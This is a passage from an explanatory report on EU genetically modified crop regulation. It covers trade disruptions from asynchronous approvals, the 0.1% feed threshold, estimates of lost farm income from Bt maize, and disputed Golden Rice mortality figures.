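Supporters can present the law as evidence that the system can correct itself. The Court exposed a problem in 2018, the Commission studied it, and elected lawmakers adopted a solution eight years after the ruling. Governments reached a qualified majority on genetically modified plants, which they have failed to do on authorisations for two decades. Members of Parliament also distinguished between older genetically modified crops and newer techniques. In December 2025, 479 of them voted against renewing the import authorisation for NK603 maize, and in June 2026, 431 voted for the new law. Parliament has 720 seats, so at least 190 members, or their replacements, must have voted against the maize and for the law.

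The voting rules may also have helped. When governments fail to agree on an import, the Commission can authorise it anyway, so supporters lose little by abstaining. A law cannot pass without their agreement, so governments that wanted gene editing had to vote for it. But the law concerned plants without genes from unrelated species, which governments may simply have found easier to accept, and one vote is not enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

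The old procedure still applies to crops with genes from unrelated species, including MON810 and maize 1507, which fall outside the new law. Parliament and the Council wrote in the law's preamble that they saw no indication that the requirements for such crops needed adapting "at the present time". GMWatch, an opponent of the law, also observes in *Review 606* that the biotech industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions on existing GMOs. The problem that lawmakers fixed was newer than the deadlock and arose from the 2018 ruling, which confirmed that the old procedure applied to gene-edited plants.

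The EU did correct itself on gene editing, but ten years will have passed between the ruling and the first day the new rules apply. The correction changed nothing for the crops that caused the deadlock. NGT-2 plants will be the test of whether the old committees can work with lighter rules. The Commission plans to have the Standing Committee vote on the detailed requirements for these plants in early 2028, under the same voting thresholds as for crop authorisations.

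## Trade disruption when countries approve at different times

Farmers in the Americas sometimes plant a new event before the EU approves it for import. Economists call this asynchronous approval. It matters because grain moves in bulk and mixes on the way, so exporters cannot keep unapproved events out of every shipment bound for Europe. Most importing countries also apply zero tolerance, which bars the sale of any shipment with a detectable trace of an unapproved event.

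### How a trace stops a ship

Maize and soybeans often travel in the same containers and ships, so every bulk cargo picks up small amounts of other material. Buyers accept material such as weed seeds, other grains and stones up to an agreed limit (Kalaitzandonakes, Giddings and colleagues, 2016, *The Impact of Asynchronous Approvals for Biotech Crops on Agricultural Sustainability, Trade*). For an unapproved event the limit is zero, even if another country has assessed the event and found it safe.

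The voyage of the cargo ship Pakrac in 2007 is a well-documented case. In early April it unloaded 6,000 tonnes of corn gluten feed and 6,200 tonnes of distillers' grain in Dublin, according to All About Feed's *Illegal animal feed impounded* (2007). Both are by-products of maize processing. The paperwork certified the feed as free of maize 59122, an event sold as Herculex RW, which American farmers had grown commercially since 2006. (Maize 1507 has a similar brand name but is a different event.)

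The ship went on to Rotterdam, where the captain gave Greenpeace activists two samples. The group's statement, *Greenpeace detects illegal transgenic maize in US shipment to The Netherlands*, reports that a laboratory found 2.4% of maize 59122 in one of them. If the Dublin feed had the same share, it contained:

12,200 tonnes × 2.4% ≈ 293 tonnes of maize 59122

Zero tolerance also applied to the other 11,900 tonnes. Irish officials impounded 7,000 tonnes and tried to recover the rest, while Dutch authorities said they would send back or burn the unused part of the Rotterdam cargo, as AFP's *Netherlands Refuses GM Corn Shipment From US* (2007) reported. The US Soybean Export Council, which represents exporters, estimated that destroying a detained feed cargo would cost $3–10 million. At that price, destroying the Dublin delivery would have cost roughly $10,000–34,000 for each tonne of unapproved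 maize in it.

The cargo arrived after EFSA had given the maize a favourable scientific opinion (eFeedLink, 2007) but before the political decision to authorise it, which the Commission made later that year.

### Rice in 2006, maize feed in 2007, soy in 2009

The rice case of 2006 involved zero tolerance but not asynchronous approval, because the United States had not approved the rice for commercial use either. Bayer had abandoned LL601, a herbicide-tolerant rice, in 2001. Five years later, traces turned up in the American supply, at about six grains in 10,000, according to the news article *Gene-Altered Profit-Killer*. European shops took American rice off their shelves, and rice futures fell by nearly 14% (Endres and Johnson, 2011, *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*). A newspaper report reposted in GMWatch's *Rice farmers biggest losers over altered rice* (2006) says that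 the contamination hurt about 40% of American rice exports. In Europe, 15 rice mills had to deal with an estimated 10,000–20,000 tonnes of rice, at a cost of €52–111 million, about 30% of which was an allowance for damage to their reputations.

Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American farmers $750 million, five times an early estimate of their market losses. It paid to end thousands of lawsuits, so the sum is a poor measure of the damage. Li, Wailes and colleagues studied the market's reaction to news of the contamination directly in *LL601 Contamination and Its Impact on U.S. Rice Prices*. They found a significant but short-lived effect on the American market and little or none on Thai rice, its main competitor.

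The only qualified majority in Smart and colleagues' voting data was on LL601 rice. Bayer had dropped the rice, so that vote was probably about import controls.

The stoppage in maize by-products lasted longer. Before maize 59122 was found in shipments, the United States sent 200,000–250,000 tonnes of corn gluten feed to the EU each month. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues date the first finds to 2006 and report that the trade then fell to almost nothing for much of the next two years and later recovered only in Ireland. EU imports had already been declining, from 4.8 million tonnes in 2000 to 2.5 million in 2006.

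These figures for 2000 and 2006 come from the European Commission's *Economic Impact of Unapproved GMOs on EU Feed Imports and Livestock Production*, published in 2007. According to the report, the damage to EU livestock farming as a whole would be limited because farmers could switch to other feeds, but countries such as Ireland, Spain and Portugal that imported much of this feed by sea would have more trouble. Moving maize from Hungary to Spain, for example, cost about €60 a tonne. The report also correctly predicted that authorising maize 59122 would not restore the trade, because companies planned to sell further new events in the United States before their export markets had approved them.

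In the summer of 2009, European inspectors found traces of unapproved maize in American soy. The soybeans were legal, but they carried maize dust. Technology Networks counted at least a dozen blocked shipments, totalling more than 200,000 tonnes. One delivery of 50,000 tonnes of soybean meal sat in the Spanish port of Tarragona, according to All About Feed's *US ships with soybean meal halted*. The refused soy was about 0.6% of the EU's typical annual soy imports, but importers feared that the whole American trade would stop.

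The Commission ended the crisis by approving the maize. It authorised three of the events on 30 October, but at least four had contaminated the soy, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *GMO Approval May Not Help U.S. Soy Shipments To EU* (2009). It later authorised another, MIR604, ten days after agriculture ministers had failed to reach a qualified majority on it (Inf'OGM, 2009). AJOT's *US soya shipments resume but more EU woes feared* reports that shipments then resumed. The Commission could act fast after a "no opinion" when livestock feed was at stake.

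### A threshold for feed

Laboratories struggle to tell a real trace of a genetically modified crop from a measurement error when the amount is near zero. In 2009, European tests detected Triffid, a genetically modified flax, in baked goods made with Canadian flaxseed. The levels were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the results may have been false positives. But several years later, Canadian flax exports were still less than half their earlier volume.

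The European Commission addressed this problem for animal feed in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 619/2011* (2011). Officials may reject feed over a trace of a covered event only if the trace makes up at least 0.1% of the feed by weight, after allowing for measurement uncertainty. According to the regulation, this is the lowest level at which official laboratories get satisfactorily reproducible results. The limit applies to each event, whether a plant carries it alone or in a stack. The Commission calls the limit a "technical zero" because it sees the regulation as harmonising zero tolerance rather than abolishing it.

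The regulation covers events that another country has authorised and whose EU application has been pending for more than three months, the time member states have to comment on an application. It also covers old events whose EU authorisation has expired. In both cases, the EU's reference laboratory must have validated a test that measures how much of the event is present, because laboratories could not otherwise measure 0.1% reliably. Laboratories must also be able to obtain certified reference material. These conditions exclude any event that its developer never submitted for EU approval, such as an abandoned genetically modified rice.

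The regulation leaves out food because most imported commodities likely to contain GMOs go into feed, where the Commission saw the greater risk to trade. The exclusion was based on trade volumes rather than safety. Because soybeans yield both feed and food, the same trace of GM material can be acceptable in soybean meal for animals but illegal in a food ingredient.

Governments were divided over even this small change. The committee failed to reach a qualified majority in early February 2011, with France among the opponents, according to a report reposted in GMWatch's *Zero tolerance of unapproved GMOs under continuing attack* (2011). Agence Europe's *End of zero tolerance for imported animal feeds* (2011) reports that the committee approved the rule on 22 February with 19 states in favour.

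The 0.1% threshold would not have made the feed on the Pakrac acceptable. It would have allowed about 12 tonnes of unapproved maize in the Dublin delivery, which contained an estimated 293 tonnes. In the soybean meal at Tarragona, it would have allowed 50 tonnes of each unapproved maize, probably far more than was present as dust in the cargo.

### What the models predicted

The Commission's 2007 report modelled a two-year halt in soy imports, in 2009 and 2010, caused by a new soybean that exporters would plant before the EU approved it. It compared three scenarios with its ordinary market forecast:

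| Suppliers cut off | Soybean meal missing | Feed spending | Pork output, 2010 | Poultry output, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost none | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| United States and Argentina | 3.3 million tonnes | +23% | −2% | −3% |
| United States, Argentina and Brazil | 25.7 million tonnes | More than +600% | −35% | −44% |

In the middle scenario, the EU would lose 14.4 million tonnes from Argentina and 2.5 million from the United States but gain 7 million from Brazil, a deficit of 9.9 million. Extra rapeseed and sunflower meal would reduce the shortage to 3.3 million. In the worst case, with Brazil cut off as well, the deficit would be 32.3 million tonnes, far more than the same substitutes could replace. The model estimated that feed spending would then increase by 2,068% in the first year and 683% in the second, but the report warned that this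 case went beyond what the model could reliably estimate.

Other economists obtained very different results for a halt in trade with all three suppliers. Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller (2014) estimated that soy prices in Europe would roughly triple. Henseler and colleagues (2013), in *On the asynchronous approvals of GM crops*, estimated a 30% rise. Nowicki and colleagues, in a 2010 report for the Commission, assumed that substitutes would be readily available and found that meat production would fall by only 3–5%. The forecasts depend heavily on how easily Europe could find other feed, and no trade stoppage of this size had tested that before.

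No such stoppage happened. The 2009 disruption mainly affected American soy, which the Commission had expected other suppliers to be able to replace. FeedNavigator's *Three speedy GM maize approvals ease soy imports* (2009) reported that Wageningen University had projected losses of €3.5–5 billion by March 2010 if no American soy arrived from October onwards. The autumn approvals meant that this condition no longer held. The projection may have been a sound warning, but it is not an estimate of what zero tolerance actually cost.

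Two Commission researchers, Stein and Rodriguez Cerezo (2010), expected the number of commercial GM events worldwide to grow from about 30 to more than 120 by 2015, which would have multiplied the chances of contamination. But new events in the major crops arrived much more slowly than such projections suggested.

### Who supplies the loss figures

Many of the best-known figures come from organisations that wanted the EU to relax its rules. American farmers claimed that the moratorium cost them $300 million a year in lost sales, according to Reuters' *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* (2006). That figure depends on how much Europeans would have bought without the moratorium, and Greenpeace argued that European buyers did not want the crops anyway.

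The European feed trade had a similar interest. Grain traders and feed makers warned that a ban on soybean meal would wipe out "entire pig and poultry production chains" (quoted in The Cattle Site's *GMO Zero Tolerance Devastates EU Livestock Feed*). FEFAC, the feed makers' association, welcomed the Commission's scenarios and used them to call for faster approvals in its *Reference and Key Message Document* (2007). All About Feed's *Concern over viability of EU livestock sector* reports that the industry also blamed zero tolerance for roughly €2.6 billion of €15 billion in extra feed costs, or about 17%, so most of the increase had other causes even by the industry's own estimate.

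Industry forecasts can later be cited as measured losses. A review by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, funded by the US Department of Agriculture, lists a loss of up to €1.6 billion to European livestock producers among the costs of actual incidents. FEFAC had forecast almost the same sum, €1.575 billion, for the 2007/08 season.

Opponents of the crops, in turn, understate the cost. GMWatch argued in 2011 that zero tolerance could not have raised feed costs, because the EU had refused no feed shipment since the summer of 2009. But traders who expect a refusal do not ship the cargo, so the rule can reduce trade even when nothing is rejected. A 2015 study by De Faria and Wieck, cited by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, found that pairs of countries with larger gaps in approval traded less cotton, maize and soybeans. This is only a correlation, but it is based on actual trade rather than the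 industry's estimates.

### Seeds held back

The worst case also stayed hypothetical because Argentina and Brazil had good reason to wait for EU approval. In 2007 the EU took about 42% of Argentina's exports of soybeans and soybean meal and 51% of Brazil's, but only 9% of American exports. Argentina assessed the effect on exports as a formal part of its approval procedure and had avoided releasing new events before the EU approved them. A European delay could therefore keep a seed from Argentine farmers even if their own regulators had no safety objection.

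Large seed companies now do much the same voluntarily. They hold back a new event until all major import markets for the crop have approved it, according to Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues. This reduces the number of rejected ships, but farmers wait longer for the seed. In a 2015 model, Kalaitzandonakes, Zahringer and Kruse estimated that a three-year delay to new herbicide-tolerant soybeans would cost the world $20 billion over ten years, split about equally between producers and consumers. Customs records could not confirm this estimate, but if it is even roughly right, delayed planting costs far more than the cargo incidents.

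### China's delays

The largest disruption of this kind took place in China. American farmers were growing MIR162, an insect-resistant maize, before China had approved it for import. Chinese authorities found it in American shipments in 2013 and 2014 and rejected more than 1.25 million tonnes of maize and distillers' grain, about six times the amount of soy the EU refused in 2009. American exports of distillers' grain to China later recovered, but maize exports had almost stopped by 2016. Chinese maize supplies and a switch to sorghum may explain part of that drop.

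China's rules almost guarantee that it approves a crop later than the country of origin does. A developer may not apply in China until the country of origin has approved the crop for the same use, and Chinese institutions then run their own field trials and food safety tests. In *Getting an Imported GM Crop Approved in China*, Jin, Drabik and colleagues (2019) examined all 50 genetically modified varieties that China approved for import between 2002 and 2017. Approval took 34 months on average, ranging from 18 months for MIR604 maize to 71 for MIR162 maize, and came an average of 4.2 years after approval in the United States.

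The process also slowed by 15–16 months after 2010. Jin and colleagues suggest political causes: public concern after China issued safety certificates for an insect-resistant rice in 2009, and the replacement of an agriculture minister who supported the crops with a less favourable one. The ministry considers social and political factors, but how much weight it gives them is unclear.

The EU was even slower than China. For the 32 varieties that both had approved, China's approval came about a year earlier on average. For the 19 that China, the EU and the United States had all approved, the process took 2.9 years in China and 4.8 in the EU. Both China and the EU could reuse American safety data, and Jin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the EU's politicised voting stage. Like Smart's averages, these figures leave out applications still waiting for a decision.

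Jin and colleagues propose that China approve a crop for import and processing as soon as its country of origin has approved it. Vietnamese law already recognises other countries' approvals. Such a rule would close most of the gap between approval dates, but the importing country would have to rely on another government's judgement of what is safe.

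## Estimates of what Europe lost in yields, income and research

Besides the disruption to trade, Europe may have lost income from crops that its farmers never planted. Economists estimate that loss by multiplying the gain per hectare, measured where a crop is legal, by the area Europeans would have planted with it. Field studies measure the gain per hectare fairly well, but the area is mostly an assumption, and changing it can change the estimate severalfold.

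### What field studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies from around the world that compared modified and ordinary soybean, maize and cotton on farms or in field trials. On average, the modified crops yielded 22% more, needed 37% less pesticide and earned farmers 68% more profit. Profit here means revenue minus variable costs, including the higher price of modified seed. That margin is often thin, so a modest rise in yield can increase it by a large percentage.

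The averages hide a big difference between the two main traits:

| Change against ordinary crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
| Pesticide cost | −43% | −25% |
| Profit | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

Insect-resistant crops accounted for 353 of the 451 yield comparisons, so they dominate the overall figure. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and profit gains were 60 points higher, with other factors held constant. Small farmers in the tropics lose more of their harvest to pests, and they pay less for modified seed because companies hold few patents there.

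The regression behind these comparisons also gives a rough figure for conditions closer to Europe's. For an insect-resistant crop in a rich country, measured by comparing average yields on farms, its coefficients add up as follows:

Outside academic journals: −0.2 + 6.6 = 6.4%
In academic journals: −0.2 + 6.6 + 12.0 = 18.4%

Klümper and Qaim suspect that reports by campaign groups understate the gains. Journals might also prefer striking results, although the two economists found no clear sign of this. They found that industry funding had no significant effect on the reported yields.

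Later figures for maize fall between the two results. *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits*, a 2018 meta-analysis, puts the yield gain at 10.1%, based on 276 comparisons with nearly identical unmodified plants. It calculates a gain of 18.1% for maize from Klümper and Qaim's data and suggests that the gap arises because they included reports not published in journals. But those reports showed smaller gains, so including them would have lowered the average. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates a gain of 10.2% for insect-resistant maize, averaged over all the countries that grow it. The reviews share some of their underlying studies, so they don't confirm each other fully independently, but about 10% is a reasonable starting point for maize in fields with corn borers.

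### Twenty years of Bt maize in Spain

Spain first planted Bt maize in 1998. The area stayed at about 21,500 hectares for several years because Syngenta, which sold the first variety, voluntarily limited seed supplies until the moratorium ended. Brookes (2019), in *Twenty-one years of using insect resistant (GM) maize in Spain and Portugal*, reports that planting expanded after 2003, when MON810 varieties became available. Since 2012, Bt maize has covered roughly 30–35% of Spain's maize land. Corn borers regularly damage about the same share, according to an estimate that comes partly from industry, so most Spanish farmers with a serious borer problem probably plant Bt maize already.

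A survey of 170 farmers in the Ebro valley in 2008 and 2009 supports this. In *The opinions of first adopters in the introduction of Bt maize*, Clop-Gallart, Estruch-Bosch and colleagues (2026) report that the odds of planting Bt maize were at least 44 times higher for farmers who knew that borers attacked maize in their area, and at least 4.9 times higher for farmers who put great weight on economic results. Most opinions about the technology made no clear difference.

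The best independent measurement of the gains from Bt maize is a survey of 402 farmers by the European Commission's research centre. *Adoption and performance of the first GM crop introduced in EU agriculture* (Gómez-Barbero, Berbel and Rodríguez-Cerezo, 2008) compared farms in three Spanish provinces over the 2002–2004 seasons. Bt maize yielded more on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in Zaragoza, where it was 1,110 kg per hectare, or 11.8%. Growers there earned up to €122 more per hectare each year. The gains were smaller in Albacete and Lleida, where Bt seed also carried a smaller price premium.

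Farmers who planted Bt maize sprayed against borers 0.32 times a year, compared with 0.86 times for conventional growers. The reduction was modest because 42% of the conventional growers didn't spray. Insecticide can't reach the caterpillars once they have bored into the stalk.

Brookes combines this survey with other studies and reports larger benefits. He puts the average yield gain in Spain at 11.5%, ranging from 1% to 30% depending on the pests. He estimates the extra income in Spain and Portugal at €173 per hectare a year, or €285.4 million in total over 1998–2018. Seed cost farmers an extra €36 per hectare, and the Spanish growers saved about €19 on insecticide. Brookes applied results from the years with studies to the years without them, so his two-decade totals are less certain than the survey results.

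Comparing farms that plant a crop with farms that don't can overstate the crop's benefit if better farmers choose it. Gómez-Barbero and colleagues found no differences in age, education, farm size or experience between the two groups, but they did not measure soil or irrigation. The comparison could also understate the benefit of Bt maize on infested fields if the farmers who skip it are mostly those with few borers, because their ordinary maize does well.

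Studies of yields and income leave out any environmental damage, which EFSA reviews separately each year. For the 2023 season, Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, found no evidence of adverse effects from growing MON810. They also found no borers with practical resistance to its protein, but could not rule out that Mediterranean corn borers in north-eastern Spain had become less susceptible to it. EFSA remained concerned about the exposure of butterflies and moths that the maize is not meant to kill.

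### From one crop to a European total

Justus Wesseler, an economist at Wageningen University, calculated in 2007 that rejecting MON810 cost the EU more than €130 million a year. He gave the figure in an interview in Resource, *Ban on gmos has a high price* (2015), without the assumptions behind it. At Brookes's Spanish figure of €173 per hectare, farmers would need to plant about 750,000 hectares to gain €130 million. That would have been 7.6% of the EU's roughly 9.9 million hectares of maize in 2013.

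The total depends heavily on that share. The table multiplies the 2013 maize area by different adoption rates, at Brookes's average gain and at the lower gain from Zaragoza:

| Share of EU maize land | Hectares | At €173 per hectare | At €122 per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, about Spain's rate | 3.2 million | €550 million | €390 million |
| 7%, about Portugal's rate | 690,000 | €120 million | €85 million |
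| 3.5%, half Portugal's rate | 350,000 | €60 million | €42 million |

These figures are total gains. Farmers in Spain and Portugal already earned about €22 million of them in 2018, so the forgone gains are smaller by that amount.

Spain's adoption rate is probably too high for the EU as a whole, even if every country had allowed planting, because borers do less damage in cooler regions and farmers' attitudes differ. Clop-Gallart and colleagues cite surveys in which most farmers in Greece, Poland and Belgium said they would plant modified maize if it were legal, while most in France and Hungary agreed with their governments' bans. In Czechia, Slovakia and Romania, farmers were allowed to plant MON810 but stopped in 2016 and 2017 because of strict administrative requirements for growing and selling it.

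In *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops* (2011), Park, McFarlane and colleagues estimated the combined loss for maize, cotton, soybean, oilseed rape and sugar beet. They estimated that farmers' margins would have been €443–929 million a year higher if farmers had planted the modified versions wherever these met an agronomic need or brought a benefit. Spread over the EU's 102 million hectares of arable land, the gain is only about €4–9 per hectare, but it would have been concentrated on far fewer farms.

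A calculation based on current margins treats crop prices as fixed. This is reasonable for Bt maize, since a few hundred thousand extra tonnes would hardly change the world price. If European farmers adopted five crops at once, prices might fall somewhat, and part of the gain would go to livestock farmers and consumers instead of the growers. Europe would still gain, but the calculation would overstate the increase in growers' income.

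Rules on coexistence, which require farmers to keep modified and ordinary crops apart, for example by leaving a minimum distance between fields, would reduce the growers' gain further. Gómez-Barbero and colleagues did not include the costs of complying in their Spanish results and warned that these costs might outweigh the gains elsewhere. In a country of small, scattered fields, complying might take much of a farmer's gain.

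Romanian farmers grew herbicide-tolerant soybeans from 1999 to 2006 but had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007, because the EU had not authorised the crop for cultivation. Brookes's 2026 paper estimates that they had gained about $45 per hectare, mostly from higher yields where the crop controlled weeds more effectively. Estimating their loss does not require a guess about adoption, because they were already growing the crop.

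In *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*, Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) estimated that wider planting of existing modified crops in Europe could avoid emissions equal to 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 7.5% of Europe's agricultural emissions. Most of the saving would come from farmers abroad clearing less forest and grassland, because higher yields in Europe would reduce its need for imported food and feed.

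That saving is also roughly proportional to adoption. If farmers planted a third of the assumed area, it would be about 11 million tonnes, or 2.5%. It also depends on how farmers and consumers respond to higher yields. Cheaper feed can increase meat consumption, and land that one crop no longer needs may go to another. A saving is plausible, but its size is much less certain than the yield gain in a Spanish maize field.

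### When it pays to wait

The estimates so far count what Europe gave up, but a regulator may still have a good reason to delay approval. Suppose a crop could do permanent damage, for instance by passing its genes to wild relatives, and better evidence will arrive in a few years. The regulator can still approve the crop later if it waits, but it cannot undo damage caused by approving the crop now. Economists call this freedom to decide later a "real option", by analogy with a financial option. Immediate approval gives up the value of that option, so the expected benefits must exceed the irreversible costs by a margin to justify it.

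Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2004) applied this reasoning to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet in *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet*. The central quantity is the maximum tolerable irreversible cost, the largest permanent harm at which immediate approval would still be justified:

I* = W ÷ [β / (β − 1)] + R

W is the reversible net benefit, mainly extra farm income, which stops if farmers abandon the crop. R is any irreversible benefit, such as lasting damage avoided through lower pesticide use. The term β / (β − 1) is the hurdle rate, the factor by which reversible benefits must exceed irreversible costs, net of irreversible benefits. It depends on how uncertain the benefits are. In the standard model, β is the solution greater than one of this equation:

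½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0

Here σ is the yearly volatility of the benefits, α their expected growth rate and ρ the discount rate. For illustration, with a volatility of 20%, no growth and a discount rate of 4%, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2. This makes both β and the hurdle rate 2, so benefits would have to be at least twice the irreversible costs. With a volatility of only 10%, β rises to about 3.4 and the hurdle rate falls to about 1.4, because there is less to gain from waiting.

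In the Resource interview, Wesseler put the cost of rejecting the sugar beet at €100–160 million a year. With a hurdle rate of 2 and no irreversible benefits, the calculation is:

€100 million ÷ 2 = €50 million a year
€160 million ÷ 2 = €80 million a year

The EU had 15 members when the moratorium began, with roughly 150 million households, so the tolerable harm is about 33–53 cents per household a year. Demont and his co-authors put it at about one euro, using their own estimates of benefits and uncertainty. They concluded that the moratorium on GM sugar beet was justified if the average household valued the possible irreversible harm at about that much or more.

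British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weed seeds, bees and butterflies in herbicide-tolerant beet than in ordinary beet. One euro a year is a small sum, and many households might pay it to prevent that harm. But their willingness to pay would not show that the harm was likely or permanent, because people may also pay to avoid a risk that does not exist. The result therefore supports neither side as clearly as the figure of €100–160 million does on its own.

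The case for waiting weakens as evidence accumulates. Farmers in the United States and Canada have grown herbicide-tolerant sugar beet since 2008, and Brookes's 2026 paper estimates their average gain at $146 per hectare, 88% of it from cheaper weed control. European regulators can study those fields, although American weeds and wild beets differ from European ones. They also have more than two decades of experience with MON810 in Spain. A regulator that waits for information should decide once it arrives, rather than keep the application open regardless of the evidence.

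### Did Europe's yields fall behind?

Heinemann and colleagues (2014), in *Sustainability and innovation in staple crop production in the US Midwest*, compared national yields since 1961. They found that Western Europe's maize yields kept pace with those of the United States, and its rapeseed yields pulled further ahead of Canada's. Europe grew almost no modified crops, so if these crops were as valuable as their supporters claim, one might expect North American yields to have pulled ahead.

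The comparison is evidence against the claim that Europe cannot keep up without the technology. It is weaker evidence of how much the technology adds, because climate, fertiliser use, farm subsidies and crop varieties also differ. For example, European farmers mostly sow rapeseed in autumn, while Canadians sow it in spring and have a much shorter growing season.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2016) looked for an effect within one country. Their report found no clear sign in national data that genetic engineering had sped up the growth of American maize, cotton or soybean yields. This can be true even though individual fields gain. If Bt maize yields 11.5% more on 32% of a country's maize land, the national average rises by:

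11.5% × 32% ≈ 3.7%

That is a one-time increase, spread over the years in which farmers adopt the crop, and ordinary breeding and changes in the weather can easily hide it. The field studies are better evidence of what an infested farm gains, but the national data are a reason not to assume the same gain on every hectare.

### Resistant weeds and buyers who want ordinary maize

Critics also argue that early gains from herbicide-tolerant crops do not last. Many American farmers relied on glyphosate alone to control weeds, and resistant weeds spread. Farmers then had to add other herbicides or return to ploughing, which raised their costs. Brookes replies that 62 weed species worldwide resist glyphosate, compared with 176 that resist a group of herbicides commonly used on conventional soybeans. He also cites research finding that new cases of resistance in the United States have appeared more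 slowly since 2005.

These numbers show that resistance is a problem of herbicides in general, but they do not measure how much farmland each species affects. A few aggressive weeds can cost farmers more than dozens of rare ones. Brookes himself accepts that overreliance on glyphosate contributed to resistance, but he argues that the crops must still be profitable because farmers keep buying them. Those purchases are good evidence that farmers still benefit, but not of how much. Estimates for Europe based on results from the first years of adoption probably overstate the gain from herbicide tolerance.

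Markets for unmodified produce could cancel the benefit altogether. Spanish growers sold Bt maize for animal feed at the same price as ordinary maize, about €0.13 per kilogram. The Zaragoza figures imply an ordinary yield of about 9,400 kg per hectare, so the premium that would wipe out the €122 gain is:

€122 ÷ 9,400 kg ≈ €0.013 per kilogram, or 10% of the price

If a buyer paid 10% extra for unmodified maize, a farmer in Zaragoza would do as well growing it as growing Bt maize. In Albacete or Lleida, a smaller premium would be enough. Neighbours who sell to such buyers can lose their premium if modified pollen reaches their fields, and a full estimate would subtract their losses from the Bt growers' gains. The French watch group Inf'OGM, reporting on two Spanish studies that reached different conclusions, stressed that Spain had no framework to ensure the coexistence of modified and unmodified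 crops.

Mould damage is another cost of not growing Bt maize. Borers open the plant to fungi that produce fumonisins, a group of cancer-causing toxins, and studies have found lower levels of them in Bt maize. Brookes knew of no public data on how many loads this saves from rejection, so neither his income figures nor the models above include this benefit.

### Field trials and the departure of BASF

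Estimates of income forgone on existing crops leave out crops that nobody developed. *When Law Governs Science* (Allmark 2025), a student thesis that reviews the literature, reports that applications for field trials in the EU fell 96%, from 139 in 2006 to six in 2022. An EU survey had already found a steep fall after 1998. The thesis gives about 1,500 trials a year for the United States, but that number comes from a 2008 report.

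Fewer trials mean fewer chances to find a useful crop and less local evidence about risk. The drop in trials doesn't measure how many useful crops were lost, since many trials would have led nowhere. The reduced evidence about risk matters for the real-option argument, because a system that delays approval until more is known also slows that learning if it discourages trials.

Approval rules are only part of the cause. In a 2003 survey, companies and research institutes blamed an unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. A faster procedure would not have removed the last two, although a long political dispute over approvals may make customers wary.

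Julian Little of Bayer CropScience, quoted in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, said that Europe's share of global agricultural research spending had fallen from a third to less than a tenth in 20 years. This is weak evidence that regulation drove billions of euros out of Europe, because the share could have fallen simply because spending grew elsewhere, and Bayer has an interest in lighter rules.

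In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant science division to the United States and would stop developing modified crops solely for the European market. Policy Options attributes the decision to regulatory delay and estimates that it lost Europe several hundred jobs and tens of millions a year in research spending. BASF cited a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. The two explanations overlap, because politicians who rejected the technology also held up its approval.

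BASF's experience with the Amflora potato probably contributed. Ordinary potatoes contain two kinds of starch, but factories that make paper or glue want only amylopectin, which made up almost all of Amflora's starch. The potato took about 13 years to win approval, in 2010, partly because EFSA had to consider whether bacteria could pick up its gene for resistance to certain antibiotics, which developers had used to identify the modified cells. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005, but the Commission did not authorise the potato until five years later.

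Farmers planted Amflora for only two seasons before BASF withdrew it from the European market in 2012, almost two years before the court annulled its authorisation. By then the Dutch starch cooperative Avebe had its own amylopectin potato, bred without genetic modification. Starch makers could get much the same product elsewhere, so the long delay probably cost them far less than it cost BASF.

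## Golden Rice and the count of lives lost to delay

The largest claims about the harm done by blocking genetically modified crops concern children's deaths in poor countries. Most are about Golden Rice, which is modified to supply vitamin A, and they range from about 100,000 deaths to eight million. The estimates differ on how many children die for lack of vitamin A, when the rice was ready for farmers and how many families would have eaten it. It is also unclear how much of the delay, if any, came from Europe, where few children lack the vitamin.

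### Vitamin A deficiency

The body needs vitamin A to see in dim light and to fight infections. People get it from foods such as eggs, milk and liver, or make it from beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. White rice contains neither vitamin A nor beta-carotene, so young children who eat little else are at risk of deficiency. Severe deficiency can scar the cornea and blind a child permanently. Most of the deaths it causes are from infections such as measles and diarrhoea.

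Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, report that more than 125 million children under five are deficient. Each year 250,000–500,000 children go blind, and more than half of them die within a year. Such figures have circulated since the 1990s, and deficiency has become much less deadly since then. Dubock, Wesseler and colleagues, in *Golden Rice, VAD, Covid and Public Health*, put its share of deaths among under-fives at 23–34% in the 1990s and about 2% in 2013. About 6.3 million children under five died in 2013, so the later share implies:

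6.3 million × 2% ≈ 126,000 deaths

Supporters of the rice still use much higher totals. *An overview of agriculture, nutrition and fortification, supplementation and biofortification* (Dubock, 2017) gives about 4,500 preventable child deaths a day, or 1.6 million a year. That is 13 times the figure implied by the other paper, which has the same lead author. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which develops the rice, says on its website that vitamin A could prevent 1.3–2.5 million of nearly 8 million child deaths a year (IRRI). Deaths of under-fives from all causes have since fallen to about 5 million a year, so an estimate of lives lost to delay based on the old totals will be far too high.

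### From the 1999 prototype to GR2E

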